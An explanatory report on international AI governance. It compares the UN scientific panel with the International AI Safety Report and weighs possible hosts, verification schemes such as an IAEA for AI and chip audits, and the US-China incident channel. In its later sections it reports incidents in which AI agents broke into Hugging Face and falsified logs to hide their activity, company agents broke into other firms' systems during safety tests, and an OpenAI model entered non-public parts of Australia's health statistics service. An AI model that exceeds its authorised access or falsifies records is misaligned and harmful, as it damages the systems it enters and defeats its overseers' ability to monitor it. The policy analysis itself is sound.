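When there are many bodies, states can choose the one that suits them, a practice political scientists call forum shopping. It tends to favour powerful states. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. But it can also get around a deadlock, as when campaigners and sympathetic governments left slow UN talks on landmines and produced a treaty banning the weapons.

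Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019. The talks moved to the OECD and led to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020, with the United States as a founding member. So a government that rejects a function in one forum may accept a version of it in another.

Cihon and colleagues left open whether one organisation or many would be better. They advised governments to monitor whether the bodies contradict one another, whether they cooperate and whether anyone fills the gaps. They also warned that the real problem might be geopolitical, in which case reorganising institutions would use up political attention and solve little. That warning looks sound in 2026, when the American government objects to any international body with authority over AI.

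Some later writers have mostly given up on a single system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* says that global governance may take a long time to emerge from summits or broad frameworks. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* looks at how distributed governance could adapt to future needs. The Roadmap that Camelli and de Mooij want from the Global Dialogue would be a compromise, with separate annexes inside a single framework.

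The case for centralising is weaker for science than for rules. If two bodies set different safety standards, a company may be unable to satisfy both. Disagreement between two scientific reports doesn't force anyone to break a rule, and it may even be informative.

### Why two scientific reports?

The fullest proposal for a split, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), is about scientific assessment. It was written after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford research group, and came out that August, a few weeks before governments agreed to create the UN Panel. At the time, the first Safety Report existed only as an interim version, and its mandate from the Bletchley summit was due to run out.

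They thought no single process could be inclusive, quick, rigorous and accepted by governments at once, because each aim conflicts with another.

They first consider how much a report should cover. A report about the dangers of advanced AI may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, among which they count China, France and poorer countries. Governments that don't find their concerns in a report have less reason to act on it. Even Ireland's adviser to the interim Safety Report objected that its general tone was "excessively negative". But a wider report takes longer to write and gives governments more to argue about. The United Kingdom and the United States might also complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

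Rigour and speed are also hard to combine. International assessments usually rely on peer-reviewed research, but much of the important work in AI appears outside journals, and writers who wait for peer review end up describing old models. Companies hold much of the newest evidence and can choose what to share. A sizeable group of competent, independent scientists therefore has to judge whether unreviewed papers and company data are good enough.

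That freedom can make the report less politically acceptable. Officials take findings more seriously when they helped draft them, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the text. The risk of weakening it is greatest where the science is uncertain, such as in estimates of how likely a future scenario is. Critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about the effects of climate change for the sake of compromise.

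Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. Scientists and governments would jointly write a broad report on AI's risks and benefits through the UN over several years, roughly as the IPCC does for climate change. A separate organisation would publish a report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. Unlike the existing Safety Report, this report would have a permanent home and long-term funding. Trusted intermediaries, perhaps the safety institutes, would collect confidential data from companies and anonymise it.

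The individual conflicts are real but don't prove that every compromise would fail. One compromise is a UN committee like UNSCEAR, where member states' scientists review the drafts. Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and UNSCEAR has only 31 member countries and avoids the subject of economic benefits. These are good reasons to expect difficulty but weaker reasons to rule the model out, and the Safety Report already used something similar with its government-nominated advisers.

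### Three possible hosts for the faster report

Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates to host the report on advanced AI against four criteria. Competence covers resources, connections and expertise. Independence means no government, company or viewpoint captures the report. Robustness means political and commercial disputes do not distort the work. Global inclusiveness requires a wide range of countries to take part, including at least those most involved in developing advanced AI.

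| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute network | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They presented these as relative, initial judgements, and several look different in 2026.

#### The safety institute network

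The network was the logical successor because the British institute had already run the interim report. The network's members had technical staff and close contact with developers, but they were new and very uneven, so its competence was uncertain. As government bodies, they were also open to domestic political pressure. The network's robustness rating was high because a small group of friendly countries doing technical work seemed unlikely to quarrel.

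That last rating now looks too generous. A new administration in Washington changed the American institute's name and priorities, and the network has changed its name too. The network also has slightly fewer members than the ten countries and the EU counted in the paper. Chinese institutions set up a counterpart in 2025, but it was not a member of the network.

The evidence on competence is better, because members of the network have tested models together, including AI agents. But the British institute still provides the Safety Report's secretariat with help only from Mila, so the network has not shown that it can share that job.

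Independence is hard to judge from outside. The UK government states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first full Safety Report. Nothing in the report's published process contradicts this, but the UK was the report's host, so its assurance is limited evidence.

#### The OECD

The OECD got the only "strong" for competence, mainly because it already produces technical reports every year, such as its *Economic Outlook*. Its weakness was that its 38 members are mostly rich countries, and their governments normally have to agree before it acts.

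The OECD combined its AI work with GPAI, which has a broader membership, in July 2024. Pouget and colleagues took this into account and still rated the OECD's inclusiveness as mixed. GPAI's members are now 46 countries and the EU, and all take part on an equal footing whether or not they belong to the OECD, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. In its written submission to the Global Dialogue, the OECD (2026) reports a community of over 500 experts, a common framework for reporting AI incidents and a monitor that uses language models to record them. In 2025 it also collected 25 reports from organisations that develop advanced AI, under a voluntary G7 code of conduct.

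But GPAI has only eight members besides the 38 OECD countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal is the only African member, and China is absent. In a statement from its New Delhi ministerial meeting, GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as its newest members. At that pace, it will not approach the UN's membership for decades.

A new member must accept the OECD's AI principles, play an active part in advancing AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts, and pay €20,000 a year. The fee is a small obstacle compared with the requirement for consensus, which would let any existing member keep China out. China nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, and might stop if the report moved to the OECD.

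#### The International Science Council

The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation of scientific bodies from around the world, including national academies. It already convenes scientific expertise for the UN. Pouget and colleagues rated it highly for independence and inclusiveness because governments don't run it and its membership is broad. They were less sure about its funding, which is often tied to individual projects, and about whether a non-governmental body could get information from AI companies.

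They cited the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, which belongs to the Council, as an example of how this could work. Countries with an interest in Antarctica fund the committee, and scientists do most of the work. It can therefore move faster than a committee of diplomats, but governments can ignore it more easily. Its findings on climate change in Antarctica have been robust, yet governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

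The Council's case has weakened since 2024 because the UN Panel now offers scientists of many nationalities who serve in a personal capacity. The Safety Report's main needs from a new host are steady funding, technical staff and access to models, and the Council is not an obvious source of any of them.

If Britain gave up the report, the OECD would probably be the most practical of the three. It has permanent staff, experience with annual reports and contacts with developers, and the British institute could give it technical help. The drawback is that the OECD would be a more Western host, and China's participation matters a great deal on this subject.

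#### Why not the UN?

Pouget and colleagues thought the UN could host the fast report but advised against it. The UN would have to spread its resources over many subjects, had no secretariat with the British institute's technical knowledge, and might compromise the report's independence by running a political process beside it. Still, they thought a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable option if only one process were possible.

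### The UN took half the advice

The UN followed their advice on scope, with the UN Panel covering the broad subject and the Safety Report the narrow one. It did not follow their advice on government involvement. The Panel publishes annually and its experts control the text, so both reports are independent and annual. The purpose of having two reports was for only one of them to be independent and annual.

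The fast report also remains in the temporary arrangement they hoped to replace, with no permanent home, guaranteed funding or lasting mandate.

One reason for the UN's choice was that governments disagreed about how much influence they should have. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offered a compromise, a version of the Oxford proposal for a council of member states beside an expert committee. The council could have changed the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds majority, and any member could have added a footnote of dissent, but no single government could have blocked publication. Trager had also been a core contributor to the two-report paper, so at least one person behind that paper thought a faster political process was worth trying. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

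Pouget and colleagues had warned against the option the General Assembly chose, a purely scientific process at the UN. They thought it might dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Both parts of this prediction can now be roughly checked.

The evidence on dilution is mixed. The preliminary report contains little on loss of control and biological weapons, as those worried about dilution would have expected. But the Panel then devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. An IPCC-style panel would have had trouble producing a brief so quickly, because governments would have had to agree on its scope and then on its summary.

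On legitimacy, the Panel got 117 votes for its members but not the support of the United States. More government involvement probably would not have won that support. American officials object to the UN having authority over AI, and a panel on which governments negotiate the findings would look more like such an authority. The United States also announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC, even though it had helped approve the IPCC's summaries for decades. Involving governments can still make a report more useful to those that want one, such as the developing countries that asked for a stronger link to the Panel.

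A body that is independent of governments can still depend on its donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the UN Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, and reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties don't show that a donor changed any finding. Pouget and colleagues worried about dependence on funders mainly at the International Science Council, but the UN Panel also relies on voluntary money.

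On balance the General Assembly's choice was reasonable, partly because of a point the paper concedes. A slow UN report makes sense if somebody else reliably produces a fast one, but nobody has guaranteed that the Safety Report will continue. If Britain stopped supporting it, an annual UN panel could take over some of the work within a year or so, while an IPCC-style panel might be halfway through a cycle.

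### Is the overlap wasteful?

Having two reports strains experts' time more than budgets, since even a properly staffed UN panel would be cheap. Yoshua Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other, and specialists in subjects such as loss of control can expect requests to review drafts of both. Small governments also have to read both, and some will have only one official for the whole subject. The most effort is wasted where the two reports summarise the same papers, as they do on safety testing.

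But some of the overlap is useful. If either report ended, the other would preserve part of the work. The two also have different standards for what to include. Maria Ressa, the UN Panel's other co-chair, told reporters that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That makes its warnings harder to dismiss but may exclude early or disputed evidence. The Safety Report doesn't need the agreement of 40 people from many disciplines, so it can more easily set out scenarios for the future.

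The two reports also reach somewhat different audiences, because they draw on experts from different sets of countries. But having two reports does not bring in the United States, whose government has distanced itself from both.

Redundancy is much less useful as a check on errors, because the two teams share contributors and sources. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophic risks from AI. If he is wrong about something important, the mistake could appear in both reports, and a government that distrusts him has a reason to discount both.

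The obvious remedy is for someone else to chair the third Safety Report, if there is one. But Bengio's reputation helped the report win attention, and his double role makes it easier to avoid accidental duplication. A milder step would be for each report to explain where and why it disagrees with the other. Governments would then get some benefit from having two reports, and readers could see whether the reports agreed only out of habit.

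Having two reports could also encourage forum shopping, with each government citing whichever suits it. Governments have little to gain from this for now, because most of the main points are the same in both reports. They can more easily exploit the difference in emphasis. For example, a government that wants to talk only about access to AI can quote the UN Panel at length and never mention the Safety Report's coverage of severe risks.

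### Which coordination tools are in use?

Pouget and colleagues wanted each report to benefit from the other without depending on it. They suggested several tools, most of them already common among international organisations. The table shows which ones connect the UN Panel with the Safety Report and gives examples from elsewhere.

| Tool | UN Panel and Safety Report | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
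| Memorandum of understanding | None seems to be public | The OECD and GPAI went further and combined their work |
| Membership or observer status | The UN nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, which has no seat on the Panel | Other international organisations can join GPAI's plenary discussions, without a vote |
| Shared experts | In use, including at the top | The OECD and the EU also nominate advisers to the Safety Report |
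| Shared staff | People from Mila have worked on both | The ITU and UNESCO lend staff to the UN Panel |
| Joint events | None seems to have taken place | GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on the last day of the 2026 summit |
| Using each other's findings | The Panel cites the Safety Report at least seven times | The Panel also draws on OECD data |

Shared experts are by far the most developed link. Besides Bengio and the two Panel members who are senior advisers to the Safety Report, Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the Panel, contributed to the report's 2025 edition.

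Bodies can use each other's findings without an agreement. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned. UN bodies used it without any formal arrangement because it was good and relevant. The Safety Report has influenced the UN Panel in much the same way, most visibly through the idea of an "evidence dilemma". The OECD lists its incident monitor and policy observatory among its resources that the Panel used.

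In its submission to the Dialogue, the OECD repeatedly asks governments to avoid duplication and to include organisations outside the UN. It has an interest in giving this advice, since avoiding duplication would often mean adopting its existing definitions and tools. The advice is still sound for something like an incident form, where a second version would mostly create extra work for companies and regulators.

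The formal tools are missing. Morse and colleagues had proposed a stronger link, in which the British institute would represent the whole network as vice-chair of a UN working group on AI capabilities and risks. The General Assembly did not include this in its resolution. Velasco and colleagues also recommended that the summits keep in regular contact with the UN, for more legitimacy, and with the safety institutes, for technical knowledge.

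Pouget and colleagues had in mind two separate teams with formal links. In practice, a few of the same people hold senior positions in both, and there are hardly any formal links. This arrangement works while those people stay. Bengio's term on the Panel ends in February 2029, and he could leave the Safety Report sooner.

A memorandum of understanding would be the most useful addition because it could outlast him. The UN could formally request the Safety Report each year as evidence for the Panel, and that request would give the British government, or a later host, a reason to keep publishing it. The memorandum would need to let each report publish without waiting for the other, so that a delay in one didn't hold up both. It would also need to avoid pressure to harmonise their findings, which would remove much of the benefit of having two reports. Pouget and colleagues also advised the UN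 not to rely on the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, since governments that had no part in it might then reject the UN's report as well.

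## Would verification and emergency response need a new organisation?

Verification and emergency response demand more than a scientific report, which experts can write from published research, or a forum, which diplomats can run with borrowed staff. Verifying a commitment means checking that a state or company keeps it, for example that nobody is secretly training a model above an agreed size. Emergency response means warning other countries about a dangerous incident and coordinating what they do, possibly within hours.

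Verification and emergency response both need access to confidential information, permanent technical staff and somebody who can decide quickly. Verification also needs legal consent to inspection, because an international inspector has no automatic right to enter a data centre.

### What existing hosts can and can't do

| Requirement | UN Secretariat | UN agency such as the ITU | Summit series | Safety institute network |
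|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential access | No | Not for AI models | No | Some members, by agreement with developers |
| Permanent technical staff | No | Standards experts, few model testers | No | Yes, in the strongest institutes |
| Rapid decisions | Can alert the Security Council | Depends on the agency's rules | No | Possible, but no member has to act |
| Legal consent to inspection | No | No | No | No international right |

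Confidentiality is hard for an organisation with 193 member states. A verifier may need to see test results, data-centre records or even a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough hardware can run the model. Existing arms-control rules limit this kind of risk. A state can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during an inspection demanded by another member. A UN agency could adopt similar rules for AI, but it would also have to convince companies that it could keep their secrets.

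The safety institute network has the strongest staff of the four, mainly because of the British institute. But the institutes work for their own governments. A British tester who finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased American model can tell the British government, and perhaps the American one, but has no duty to tell the Brazilian government.

Some UN agencies can act quickly because their rules authorise one person to act. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after hearing from a committee of experts. In January 2020 that committee was divided when it first met about Covid-19, and the declaration came a week later. That is fairly fast for an epidemic, but a cyberattack by AI agents would require a much faster response.

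Consent to inspection can come from a treaty, a national law or a contract with a company. None of the four hosts has a treaty that covers AI models. National institutes can sometimes rely on national laws or contracts. These are enough to check a domestic company, but not a foreign government.

An emergency warning system needs much less than an inspectorate, and governments have set one up quickly before. In 1986 the Soviet Union waited more than two days to announce the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Five months later, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted a convention that requires states to report such accidents, and it took effect the following month. They needed no new organisation because the IAEA could already receive and pass on the reports. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, though an existing agency could take on the work if it hired technical staff.

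### An agency modelled on the IAEA

IAEA inspectors mostly check declarations. A country without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If something is wrong, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

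An AI agency could ask states to declare their largest data centres and planned training runs, then check these declarations against the chips on site and records of their use. Supporters also like the IAEA's arrangement, in which states accept inspections in exchange for technical help.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the analyses that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. The Advisory Body had similar doubts in 2024, when it decided against recommending an agency.

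One objection is that the IAEA has struggled with enforcement. It found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration and reported the country to the Security Council in 1993, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but governments could not agree on a response that worked. An AI agency would face this problem wherever it was based.

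Another objection is that software is harder to track than uranium, though this applies more to copies of finished models than to training. Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that inspectors could cope if they focused on chips and developed the methods early. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But they are harder to detect than nuclear material because they don't emit radiation, and releasing a model's weights has no real parallel in nuclear technology.

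Critics also say that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead the work, and that governments don't agree on the danger the way they did after Hiroshima. The last point has weakened a little since the incidents of 2026, as the September call to explore an institution for verification shows, but neither the United States nor China was among the call's first signatories.

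An AI agency may differ most from the IAEA in which countries it would have to inspect first. The NPT requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept them only voluntarily. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because they have most of the leading developers.

The nuclear superpowers eventually inspected each other without an international organisation. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors worked at a Soviet missile plant and Soviet inspectors at an American one. Hickey's study of that treaty, which Hatz also reviews, concludes that inspectors must be able to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. That would be difficult for AI, because a data centre training a banned model can look much like one used to answer customers' questions.

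### Belfield's four linked institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that would support one another. He tries to solve the problem of consent by making access to advanced chips depend on giving consent.

| Institution | Purpose | Early steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules | Prevent unsafe or secret training | Companies report large training runs, data centres, security measures and test results | Regulators approve training and release; auditors visit data centres |
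| International AI Agency | Align and monitor national rules, and share AI's benefits | Safety institutes test models; governments develop safeguards at the summits | The agency monitors compliance and tries out inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Reward states that comply | Each advanced chip gets an ID in a registry | Random audits and tracking features on the chips |
| US-led partnership of allies and companies | Train the most advanced models in secure facilities | A pilot project | The partnership absorbs other projects, then seeks agreements with adversaries |

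The domestic rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power. In 2024 the common figure was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Belfield expected to rise. The threshold would spare small companies and let regulators act before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The agency would then certify each country's rules. A state without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips, and a company that ignored its own government's rules could not accumulate enough chips for a large training run. Belfield thinks this could work because the chip supply is so concentrated. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, he writes, while each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers. He also estimates that regulators would need to watch only five to ten of the largest AI companies.

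He describes one verification method that would reveal few secrets. An auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip did not answer in time, it might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the computation.

The plan depends on the most capable models continuing to need enormous computing power. Belfield says the plan would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites. He also warns that weak security could undermine the rules, because someone could steal a model that had passed every test. He wrote that in 2024 no AI company had protection likely to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees.

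The political assumptions have held up less well. Belfield counted a 2023 order by President Biden among the first steps towards domestic rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American scheme for early government access to new models is voluntary. The threat of losing chip imports is also weaker against China than against most other countries, because China makes AI chips of its own.

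China would have another reason to object. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, in another study that Hatz reviews, say the Soviets saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would probably see a similar plan for AI the same way. An American-led partnership that controlled both the best models and the best chips would invite that comparison, especially since agreements with adversaries come last in Belfield's sequence.

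Safety institutes can test models together and governments can negotiate safeguards at a summit before the rest of the plan, such as a chip treaty, is in place. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, so these early steps are important.

### A platform built inside the UN

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes putting these powers inside the UN. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

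They want a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built on the UN's digital office and other UN bodies. It would coordinate, set standards and have the "necessary implementation and oversight authority". States would gradually take on binding obligations through international conventions. They argue that work on AI is scattered across the UN, and that the UN can balance the interests of rich and poor countries better than a small group can.

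Under the proposal, experts would deal with routine risks, specialised organisations with risks in their own fields, and ministers or heads of government with the most serious ones. The UN Panel could support a system for identifying new risks and giving early warning. In an emergency, governments could jointly suspend hazardous research, stop a model's deployment or restrict its funding.

This proposal is more ambitious about emergencies than anything governments have given the UN so far. But it leaves open the hardest questions in designing an emergency body: who could order a company to stop, what evidence they would need, and whether a government could veto the order. The platform would be slow if every affected government had to agree, but majority decisions would give both the United States and China reason to stay out.

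The General Assembly can create the platform and ask states to cooperate, but its resolutions cannot force a state to admit inspectors. Binding powers would have to come from the later conventions, and would apply only to states that ratified them. This would mean slowly building a new organisation inside an old one. That could save time at the start, though the digital office would first need technical staff.

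The UN is also not currently offering to supervise governments. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform" and described its role as helping different national approaches work together, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Governments could still ask for something stronger.

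### What companies asked for after the summer's incidents

The incidents of summer 2026 made emergency response more urgent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An organisation investigating such an attack could not rely on the records the agents left, so it would need staff who could reconstruct what happened, and probably the developer's help.

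The Ukrainian site LB.ua reported that in September the heads of the largest American AI companies called for slower development of the most powerful models. By then Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally.

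According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies can consent to inspection in this way without a treaty. Inspections could start within months, and the evaluators could learn how to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave, and nothing obliges its competitors to follow. A shared pace is harder still, because each company would want proof that the others were keeping to it.

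Altman and Amodei took their requests for incident reporting and verifiable agreements to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Council was a sensible audience because it can meet at short notice and make decisions that bind every member state. It created a special commission to inspect Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2004 it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists.

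In theory, then, the Council could set up an AI inspectorate much faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. But the United States and China could each veto any inspection of their own developers, so the Council would be more useful for acting against criminals, or a smaller state that sheltered them, than for checking the countries that build the most advanced models.

### The US–China channel

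The most concrete step by governments came from a bilateral meeting. At talks with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, the United States proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI talks took place during regular trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had said that the two sides discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government, Arab48 reported.

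Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called them a dialogue on AI.

In November, Bessent said the two governments were establishing the channel and expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November, they had not said who would staff the channel or which incidents would count, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had planned another exchange for that month but had not announced a separate date, and VOA reported that it was likely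 to take place around a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

The undecided details will determine whether the channel works. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents to their governments. They would then need a threshold for sending a warning, and probably dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutes.

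Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. The two could look identical to the victim, and a government that mistakes an accident for an attack might retaliate. The World Internet Conference suggests borrowing from the scale that nuclear officials use to rate accidents. A similar scale for AI could help officials choose a threshold, but they could not use it to determine whether an attack was intentional.

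### Why the first channel was bilateral

The two governments had strong reasons to start with each other. They host most of the leading developers, so one or the other could often stop the system causing an incident. They can also do each other enormous harm if they misunderstand an incident. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger with nuclear weapons, so they opened a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might lead to a nuclear explosion.

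A bilateral deal was also easier to make. Two presidents could approve it at a summit without a treaty or a vote, and officials could discuss it in trade talks that were already under way. Sharing a secret with one rival is risky, and sharing it with 192 other governments would be riskier. The American government had another reason to prefer a bilateral deal, since it rejects global governance of AI but evidently accepts a deal with one country that leaves its authority intact.

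UN leaders may not have seen this as competition. Guterres had urged the United States and China to talk about the future of AI, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). By contrast, the World Internet Conference warned in 2025 that bilateral agreements were weakening the coordination of international rules.

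The channel is modest, however, and neither government has promised to let the other inspect a data centre or verify a warning. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the current relationship could support. Governments still need another way to verify commitments, unless the two countries eventually agree on inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987.

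The channel may also fail when relations are worst. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. Their defence officials first met in a separate crisis-communication group on 2 and 3 November 2026. This second line may be available if diplomats close the AI one, though both would be vulnerable to the same quarrel.

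### What other countries don't get

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered Australia's health statistics service. OpenAI said the model had reached parts that were not public, but reported no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. Nothing that the United States and China have published suggests that their arrangement would lead either of them to warn the country affected by an incident like this.

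Australia has an intelligence alliance with the United States, but Kenya or Brazil would have to rely on the goodwill of Washington, Beijing or the company responsible. They also have no say in the reporting threshold, so Washington and Beijing could decide that a breach was too small to report even if it was very serious for the country where it happened. The two governments could also agree to keep an incident quiet if both wanted to protect their AI industries.

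Other countries may have useful information too. If an American AI agent breaks into computers in several places, officials in Nairobi might notice before anyone in Washington. But they could not send a warning through a channel with only two members.

The two governments could reduce these problems without opening their talks to everyone. They could promise to warn any country whose systems an incident has affected, and send a version of the warning without sensitive details to an international contact point. The contact point would not need inspection powers. The ITU or the safety institute network could take on the role, provided countries outside the network could also send and receive warnings.

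At the Global Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 session. Compatible reports would let a country's officials describe a breach in terms that others understood, but someone would still have to be on duty at all hours to receive them.
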